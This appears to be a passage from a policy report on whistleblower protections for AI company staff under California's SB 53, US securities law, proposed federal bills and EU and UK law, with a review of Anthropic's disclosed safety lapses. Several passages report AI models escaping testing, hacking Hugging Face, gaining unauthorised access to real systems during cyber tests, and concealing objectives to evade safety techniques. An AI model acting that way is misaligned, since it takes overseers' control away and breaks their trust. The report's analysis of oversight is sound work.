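An engineer who maintains the filters may well be responsible for "addressing" the risk, and so be a covered employee. Two engineers who noticed the same fault could have different rights because their job descriptions differ.

A contractor who spends six months trying to defeat the model's safeguards might find the same problem as the evaluator, but neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 protects him. If he worked full-time for Anthropic on a long contract, he could argue in court that he was really an employee. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but it does not protect people who report, and most such incidents involve harm that has already happened. His safest option may be to tell a covered employee, who could then make a protected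 report.

SB 53 does not protect the evaluator if she gives her results to a journalist instead of the attorney general, even when the danger is imminent. Anthropic could dismiss her for breaking her confidentiality clause and perhaps sue her.

Going to the attorney general first would help her only a little. Anthropic could not punish her for that report, but if it dismissed her after the newspaper article, it could point to the article in court as an obvious independent reason. SB 53 has no equivalent of the right-to-warn letter's protection for going public as a last resort, no matter how long the attorney general takes to respond.

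### The argument over narrow coverage

Early drafts of the bill covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. In June 2025, an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended that the law protect all employees, contractors and third parties. Amendments between 2 and 5 September then narrowed the bill so that only staff with safety responsibilities were protected when reporting dangers. A California State Assembly committee warned in its analysis that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill, because the latest amendments had appeared only at the end of the previous week.

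It is not clear who asked for the change. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who was involved. A spokesman said Wiener had talked with the trade group TechNet and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". This does not show that Anthropic wanted narrower protection. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed the whistleblower protections among the bill's main requirements.

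Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, gave the best public defence of the narrowing. He argued that if too many people had these protections, many more might use them unfairly against companies, and that companies had a legitimate interest in keeping their trade secrets. Another argument is that people who work on safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports because they can better judge a danger. An attorney general's office with few AI specialists could waste a lot of time on alarming rumours from people who misunderstood an internal discussion.

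Concern about trade secrets is a good reason to limit who can *receive* a report, and SB 53 already does that. Its recipients are officials and people inside the company, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. Allowing a product engineer to contact the attorney general would not make a model's design public. The law also requires reasonable cause, so it already doesn't protect baseless accusations.

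The strongest argument against excluding contractors is their expertise. AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and evaluate their risks, so some of the best-informed people have the least protection. The Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors as well as employees. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, backed an early draft but called the narrower definition "concerning".

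Section 1102.5 still protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53. But employees outside safety roles have no protection for reporting a danger that the company's framework failed to anticipate, which is when a warning might be most valuable.

### The law in use

No retaliation complaint or lawsuit under section 1107.1 appears to have become public by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. Employees may have used the law without the public knowing, because internal reports and reports to the attorney general are normally confidential.

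The clearest public allegation under the wider act came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the group had accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. SB 53 had by then made those commitments legally binding, so an OpenAI employee with evidence of the alleged breach could have made a protected violation report. A year earlier, such a report would have concerned only a voluntary policy.

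Later in the year, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Wiener called this a mistake. The gap exists partly because the law normally counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. A covered employee who had warned of the escape beforehand would have needed reasonable cause to believe it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

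OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Other states have copied parts of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois and describes the approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while empowering government bodies to verify their claims.

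The law still does little to verify compliance. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that it has no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks, so enforcement has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Earlier drafts mentioned third-party audits, but the final law does not require them. California therefore depends heavily on employees to reveal breaches, and the attorney general's first annual report, due in 2027, should give some indication of whether they are doing so.

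## US federal and European whistleblower law

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. An Anthropic employee in Seattle whose contract falls outside California law may therefore have to rely on securities law, which protects people who report that a company has deceived its investors. Congress did not write these protections with dangerous AI models in mind, but Anthropic now describes its safety practices to people who buy its shares, and a false description could be fraud.

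### When a safety lapse deceives investors

Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out a material fact. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

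The Supreme Court confirmed in 2024, in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners*, that silence alone does not violate Rule 10b-5. If Anthropic skipped a safety test that the RSP required and told investors nothing about its testing, it would have broken its policy but probably not the rule. If it told investors it had run every required test, that statement could be fraud. The law is stricter about the registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. The company is liable to investors for a material error in that document even if the error was honest.

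Companies can also mislead investors outside their financial documents. Courts have applied Rule 10b-5 to press releases, so a false Risk Report might violate it too if investors would reasonably take the report into account.

Materiality would often be the hardest part to establish. Anthropic's share sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Investors in a company that size might not care that one team ran its AI agents unmonitored for five weeks, even if leaving the lapse out of a Risk Report plainly breached the RSP. They would care much more about a security hole that let a rival steal a model. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company told investors little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second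 prospectus for the public. Whistleblower protection under securities law has the same limitation, because a danger to the public counts only if it also matters to investors.

### Reporting to the SEC

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The programme's Rule 21F-17 prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement for that purpose. The SEC has also treated a contract's wording alone as a violation, without evidence that it stopped anyone from reporting.

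The rule applies to private companies too. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 to settle SEC charges over its separation agreements. The agreements let departing employees contact the agency but made them give up any award for doing so.

If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Its largest award, in 2023, was nearly $279 million. If an employee reports internally first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the tip as if it had received it on the date of the internal report. People who learn of a violation through a company's compliance process, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might, generally must wait 120 days before they can qualify for an award.

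Dodd-Frank also lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation directly in federal court and recover double their lost pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this protection to people who have reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had complained only to senior management before he was fired, so it did not cover him. Conscientious employees who first give their company a chance to fix a problem therefore lack this protection until they report to the SEC.

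### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

The best-known attempt to use these rules against an AI company began in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, when one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the SEC. They followed it with a letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave the letter to the press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

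Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the whistleblowers' law firm, described OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements as illegal in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) and argued that they blocked employees from taking AI safety concerns to federal regulators. Under Rule 21F-17, the contracts could be unlawful by themselves, so the complaint did not depend on showing that OpenAI had built anything unsafe or lied to an investor.

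The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses contained no exemption for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. But the exit agreement Vox obtained let former staff give information to government agencies, so this allegation may have concerned other contracts. The whistleblowers also alleged that OpenAI made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower awards, as VCPost's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC to Investigate 'Restrictive' NDAs* (2024) reported. The exit agreement supports this second allegation, which closely resembles the one Monolith had paid to settle less than a year earlier.

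The lawyers also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which gives a person immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report a suspected violation of law. This matters at AI companies because evidence of a safety failure will often include trade secrets.

Grassley (2024) wrote to Sam Altman on 1 August that he was concerned OpenAI's agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. A lawyer for the whistleblowers told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). No public enforcement action against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have followed by early December 2026.

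The SEC normally keeps investigations confidential, so it may have looked into the complaint and closed it. The lack of a public result weakens the case as a precedent. OpenAI had begun releasing former staff from non-disparagement obligations before anyone filed the complaint, so press coverage is the likelier reason for the releases. An Anthropic employee can take some confidence from Rule 21F-17 and from settlements like Monolith's, but there is no known ruling about an AI company.

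### What Anthropic's public offering changed

Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that it had priced its shares at $83 and that the SEC had declared its registration statement effective that day. It expected the shares to begin trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

The offering brings Anthropic under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report certain kinds of fraud or a violation of any SEC rule. The act covers companies that have registered shares or must file periodic reports with the SEC. The duty to file starts when a registration statement takes effect, so Anthropic's staff gained this protection on 18 November. An employee who complained about a draft of the filing in October and lost their job before the registration took effect would probably not be protected.

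Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports like Somers's, if they are made to a supervisor or to anyone at the company with authority to investigate. It also protects reports to a federal agency or a member of Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. If the department takes more than 180 days to reach a final decision, the employee can go to federal court, even if their contract requires private arbitration. An employee who wins can get their job back and recover lost pay. They have to show only that the report contributed to the company's decision to act against them, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that they do not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

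Staff whose contracts are under California law gain less from this than staff in states with weaker laws, because section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected them if they told a supervisor about a violation of federal law, including securities fraud. They mainly gain a federal claim that arbitration cannot block and clear protection when they go to Congress.

In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's private contractors from retaliation by the contractor. A tester at an outside firm could use this protection if the firm dismissed him for reporting that Anthropic had deceived investors. A freelancer whom Anthropic stopped hiring would have a much harder case.

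Listed companies must also let employees send concerns about accounting and auditing to the board's audit committee confidentially and anonymously. The committee consists of independent directors, so this route avoids the management conflict in Anthropic's RSP channel. But the law doesn't require the committee to accept complaints about other subjects, such as a biology evaluation.

### What Anthropic told investors about the RSP

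Anthropic told investors that it would apply the RSP and its Frontier Safety Roadmap, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). But much of what it told them about safety consists of warnings.

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 filing to threats to its business, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company disclosed that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also said that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

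Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim later that Anthropic deceived them. But a company can mislead people by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, for allegedly doing this. Alphabet had warned investors of possible privacy failures. After it discovered a serious privacy bug, it told them that its risks had not materially changed.

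Anthropic changed a warning of this kind within a week. In the first filing, on 26 October, it cautioned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. Zinner compared the versions and found that on 2 November Anthropic added that this had already happened. Anthropic also said in the 2 November version that it might "imminently meet" the RSP's threshold for accelerated research, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. It removed the statement about current models on 10 November, when it announced that it had met the threshold.

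Zinner found no separate announcement of that decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its RSP page, so investors seem to have been the first outsiders to hear of it. The pressure to keep a registration statement accurate may have led Anthropic to disclose a safety finding sooner than the RSP would have. This is uncertain because METR had published its own assessment five days earlier and Anthropic had said it planned to publish more on acceleration soon.

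The 2 November amendment also included a statement closer to a promise. Yang (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to preserve human control. An employee who knew that such a project was already under way would have a strong argument that the statement was false. If Anthropic changed its plans later, the statement would still have been true when made.

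Mowshowitz thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. A reader may well agree, but misplaced emphasis is seldom fraud, and a whistleblower would need to point to a specific statement and a fact that contradicts it.

### An engineer who knows that a safeguard is off

Suppose Anthropic states in its prospectus that copying an unreleased model's weights requires a second person's approval. An infrastructure engineer in Seattle discovers that her team switched off the approval step in August because it slowed training, and that her manager knows.

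This is about as strong as a securities report on AI safety could be. The statement concerns a present fact, she can check it against the system's logs, and investors would want to know that one person could take the company's most valuable asset. To be protected, she must believe that the company is misleading investors, and that belief must be reasonable for someone with her knowledge, but she does not have to prove fraud.

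Her choice of recipient determines which laws protect her:

- If she tells a senior manager, Sarbanes-Oxley protects her but Dodd-Frank doesn't. She should say in writing that the prospectus is wrong. If she writes only that the weights are insecure, Anthropic could argue that she never reported fraud.
- If she uses the anonymous RSP channel, Sarbanes-Oxley should cover the report, because the people who receive it can investigate. But if the company later dismissed her, she would have to show that someone there knew or suspected that the report was hers.
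- If she writes to the SEC, both laws protect her and she may qualify for an award. Anthropic cannot use her confidentiality agreement to stop her, though she would be wise to see a lawyer before copying any documents.
- If she gives the story to a newspaper, she probably has no protection under either law. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper.

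The SEC could fine Anthropic, and the company would probably have to correct its statement, which would make the lapse public. The agency has no general power to make an AI company restore a safeguard, but Anthropic would almost certainly do so once investors and possible thieves knew about the gap.

Her case would be much weaker if Anthropic had written only that it aims for strong security, because a court might treat that statement as an aspiration. The same California appeals court treated Hewlett-Packard's ethics code that way in 2017, after the company's chief executive had broken it. If the prospectus did not mention how Anthropic controls access to its weights, she might have found a breach of the RSP's security commitments but no deception of investors.

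### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect the engineer regardless of what Anthropic had told investors. It would forbid retaliation against people who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

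The bill would therefore cover much of what the right-to-warn signatories were worried about in 2024. An evaluator who thought a lawful release was dangerous could take her results to a regulator or a member of Congress, or raise them inside the company. Her belief would have to be reasonable, but she would not have to identify a law the company had broken. She would not be protected if she went to the press, and the bill would probably not cover a complaint that a Risk Report was late.

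The bill's remedies resemble those in existing financial law. A whistleblower would complain to the Department of Labor and could move to federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. A successful claimant could get their job back and receive double back pay, plus compensation for other harm. The company could not use an employment contract, severance agreement or compulsory arbitration clause to make staff give up these rights. The bill does not offer awards like the SEC's.

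*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the bill the most robust proposal so far. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment strengthens the proposal by covering contractors as well as employees. Neither the original bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

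### Other federal bills and the threat to state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. Its whistleblower section shares several strengths with Grassley's bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. It requires only a reasonable belief, covers reports made inside or outside the company, and stops employers from forcing disputes into arbitration.

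For three years, this draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those the bill would "federalize". The office said that whistleblower standards belonged at the federal level and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. Grassley's bill would add federal protection without overriding state AI laws in this way.

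The change might affect an Anthropic evaluator in San Francisco less than it first appears. The draft would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it uses the same thresholds for catastrophe as SB 53. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law, so it could still protect her if she reported a breach of the new federal rules. But she could lose SB 53's specific protection for danger reports and its requirement for monthly updates, unless the federal law contained equivalents.

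In July, members of the House introduced the Frontier Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Audits could help whistleblowers indirectly, because an employee could point an auditor to a problem and the auditor could confirm it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's leaked proposal, which would also have overridden state law, was a variation on this bill.

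A separate Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported growing support from both parties after staff at Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risk. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the election, and President Trump dismissed the urgency of regulation.

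### Too weak, or too broad?

Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, argue that the federal proposals still don't address some of the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. They give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A test that makes the employer prove it would have fired her anyway helps, but she would still face months or years of litigation while people in her field knew about the accusation.

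Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that overriding state law would be a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard for AI rules into a maximum. His argument is persuasive for whistleblowing, since California has passed protections and Congress has not. It is weaker against Grassley's bill, which would leave the state protections in place.

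The main argument for caution is that people could use the word "danger" too loosely. Many AI researchers sincerely believe that building more capable models is dangerous in general, and a company could not function if every such disagreement became a protected report. Requiring a danger to be "substantial and specific" is meant to prevent this. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under the same standard for decades, and that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking.

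The standard may be harder to apply to AI, however. In a 2008 case brought by a former chief of the US Park Police, a federal appeals court considered the likelihood, timing and severity of the harm. Judges can estimate what happens when there are too few police on a road, but experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and when it might happen. An employee therefore could not be sure in advance that a court would find a warning specific enough. A report that a particular model had escaped its test environment would probably be specific enough, while a report that the company was moving too fast probably would not.

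Companies can also reasonably worry about sensitive information being disclosed outside the company. A member of Congress is a lawful recipient under Grassley's bill, but a congressional office may be a poor place to keep instructions for defeating a model's weapons safeguards. Lawmakers could address this by naming an agency with secure systems and technical staff to receive the sensitive details, without narrowing who may report.

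### Staff in Europe

US courts have generally refused to apply the retaliation provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank to people who work abroad, although anyone in the world can send the SEC a tip and receive an award. Anthropic's staff in Dublin or Paris would rely instead on their country's law implementing the 2019 EU Whistleblower Directive. The EU's AI Act extends the directive's protection to people who report breaches of the act, with effect from 2 August 2026.

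The directive covers a wide range of people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. They can report inside the company or directly to the authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, launched an encrypted online tool for reporting suspected breaches anonymously.

Unlike SB 53 and US securities law, EU law also protects a person who goes public if the authorities have failed to take appropriate action in time, normally three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. This comes close to the right-to-warn letter's fourth principle but adds a deadline.

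The report still has to concern a breach of EU law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, so a serious breach of the RSP could often breach the act too. Missing an RSP deadline for a document would not breach the act unless the act also required that document.

London and Zurich are outside the EU. British law protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, if they reasonably believe that the danger is real and that reporting it is in the public interest. An Anthropic researcher in London may therefore be better protected than a colleague in Seattle when warning about a lawful but dangerous model.

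## How Anthropic's past shortfalls and staff warnings became public

Anthropic's staff have had a channel for reporting breaches of the RSP since 2024, and SB 53 has protected some employees since January 2026. Over the same period, the company has admitted several shortfalls, outsiders have found others, and a few employees have warned the public under their own names.

### The shortfalls Anthropic admitted in October 2024

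When Anthropic replaced the first version of the RSP in October 2024, it also published the results of a review of how well it had followed that version. It conceded that it had not met the "full letter" of the policy in four respects:

- It finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, which are ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
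- The policy called for a safety buffer, so that a test would raise the alarm while a model was still well short of danger, even if its effective compute then grew sixfold. In one area Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish this buffer and relied on observation and rough predictions.
- It changed the tasks in its test of how well models work autonomously without first amending the policy, which on one reading it had to do.

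The three extra days hardly matter, and Anthropic says it used them to improve the tests. Weak elicitation is more serious because it can make a dangerous model look safe, and the first RSP relied on the tests to detect when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated any model's capabilities, and judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

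These are the clearest known cases of noncompliance, because Anthropic itself says it fell short. Outsiders could hardly have detected them. Anthropic had already recorded the elicitation gaps in an internal report, so some staff knew about them before the public did. Anthropic did not date most of the shortfalls, but none can have been more than 13 months old, because the first RSP had been in force for only that long.

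Disclosing these problems had few consequences for Anthropic, because its new policy removed most of them by changing the rules. For example, the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and clarified whether changing a test required an amendment. Anthropic said it had learned that it needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking its own compliance. It may have needed both, but only better tracking makes breaches easier to catch.

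### Promises that outsiders found missing

In the first RSP, Anthropic also promised to define the evaluations for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, so that the tests would be ready before a model needed them. Outsiders who compared later versions of the policy found the promise missing, and some accused the company of quietly abandoning it.

Anthropic answered that dangerous capabilities do not fall naturally into numbered levels, so defining tests one level at a time would complicate the policy for little benefit. In March 2025, it made a general commitment to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. This approach is reasonable but weaker than the old promise, because the company now reconsiders the thresholds when it upgrades its safeguards rather than before it trains the model that needs them.

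On the public evidence, Anthropic amended the policy rather than broke the promise, because it first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a model in May 2025, when the promise was no longer in force. It would have been noncompliant if it had trained a model with ASL-3 capabilities while the old wording still applied and the ASL-4 tests did not exist. Nobody can determine whether that happened by comparing the two versions of the policy without also knowing what Anthropic was training and when.

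Outsiders have noticed other changes the same way, including the removal of the pause commitment that Williams and Freund analysed. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from whether a model could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Three months later Anthropic reported that its models might give those attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold.

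Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he now takes such policies seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or otherwise get around it. He thinks the rules can sometimes be loosened, but that companies should be much slower to loosen them when a model is about to test them.

After version 3.0 of the policy appeared, some readers also pointed out that its threshold for automated research could refer to either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. Within six weeks, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If the threshold had referred to researcher productivity, the company would have appeared to be far past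 it.

### Eleven months without biological filters

The most serious lapse Anthropic has disclosed involves the filters that stop its models from helping someone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where people give feedback on Anthropic's models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging.

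Anthropic revealed this in its August 2026 Risk Report, about four months after the gap closed and 15 months after it opened. It had used Claude to search every message people sent while the gap was open for harmful biology. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from contractors whose job was to attack the model. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

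No source calls this a breach of the RSP, but it fits that description better than anything Anthropic admitted in 2024. The company had put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025 and was supposed to maintain them. Its best defence might be that the protections were never meant to be identical for everyone, since in October 2024 it had described plans to relax them for trusted partners, with careful vetting to make up for the missing filters. But outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

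The gap also made Anthropic's February Risk Report wrong. The report rated the risk from the company's models as very low without considering the feedback platforms. Anthropic has since changed the rating to low.

A reporting channel does little to catch a mistake like this one, because people can report only what they have noticed. The filters left no record of the traffic they failed to check, and whoever applied the setting may not have known what it did. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about.

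Outsiders led Anthropic to discover other failures. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and were using them for unassigned work. The models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which the contractors could access without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the public did not find out until August.

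Another company's disclosure led Anthropic to a third problem. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because someone had misconfigured an outside firm's test environment. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and told the public a week later. The RSP sets no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so these incidents are not clearly breaches of it either.

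For the August report, Anthropic also gave a Claude model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. Claude's review took 24 minutes and was mostly favourable. But Claude judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported, and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models are aligned. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair.

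As a result, readers know that an important incident is missing but not what happened. An employee with the same access might have reached the same view but would have risked a confidentiality dispute by publishing it. The review's weakness is that Anthropic chose its own product as the reviewer and decided whether to publish the result.

The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, because Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it did not have to and he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. He added that this assumed the company was not silently leaving out the worst of them, and a voluntary disclosure can't establish that.

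### What METR found behind the August report

METR has found weaknesses in both Risk Reports by reading nonpublic material. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about automated research. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. Much of the case rested on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Finding this error in the public report required access to nonpublic material. METR did not allege that Anthropic had broken the RSP.

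The disagreement over the August report was more consequential because it concerned whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, which is the RSP's threshold for automated research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

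The public sentence therefore accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the doubt. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 12 weeks after the Risk Report. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

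None of this shows a breach, and METR did not allege one. Anthropic could honestly have believed that it was still below the threshold. In February the company had warned that its earlier threshold for automated research was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Still, wide internal access to unredacted reports should help staff notice gaps like the one between the two versions. If any of them objected in August, that has not become public.

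METR's findings depended on the access Anthropic allowed. From 12 August to 29 October, the company gave it internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, but could refuse individual requests. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day as the review of the August report. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, although they would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

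Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the redacted evidence included METR's reasons for believing that AI was now the main cause of the speed-up. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, whom Brinsa identifies as the Responsible Scaling Officer once again, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

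His reason is serious. If AI research really is accelerating, publishing the methods could make the whole industry more dangerous. But the same information is commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the redacted material.

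METR's terms for reviewing Anthropic's work have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report in October, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing, but under such terms the public might never have learned of an unfavourable review. For the November work, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

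Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She compared the public report with the text of the RSP and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Four days later, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. Outsiders came close to the right answer once they had some internal data, although most of it was still missing.

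### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. More than 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The article's headline gave him three years at "the lab", but that includes his time at OpenAI.

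He had been at Anthropic for only four months. Axios reported that he left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He pointed out that he could no longer gain from a higher Anthropic valuation, and giving up the money makes his warning harder to dismiss as marketing.

The Axios headline called him a whistleblower. In the same article, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would in future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He did not claim to have evidence of a breach.

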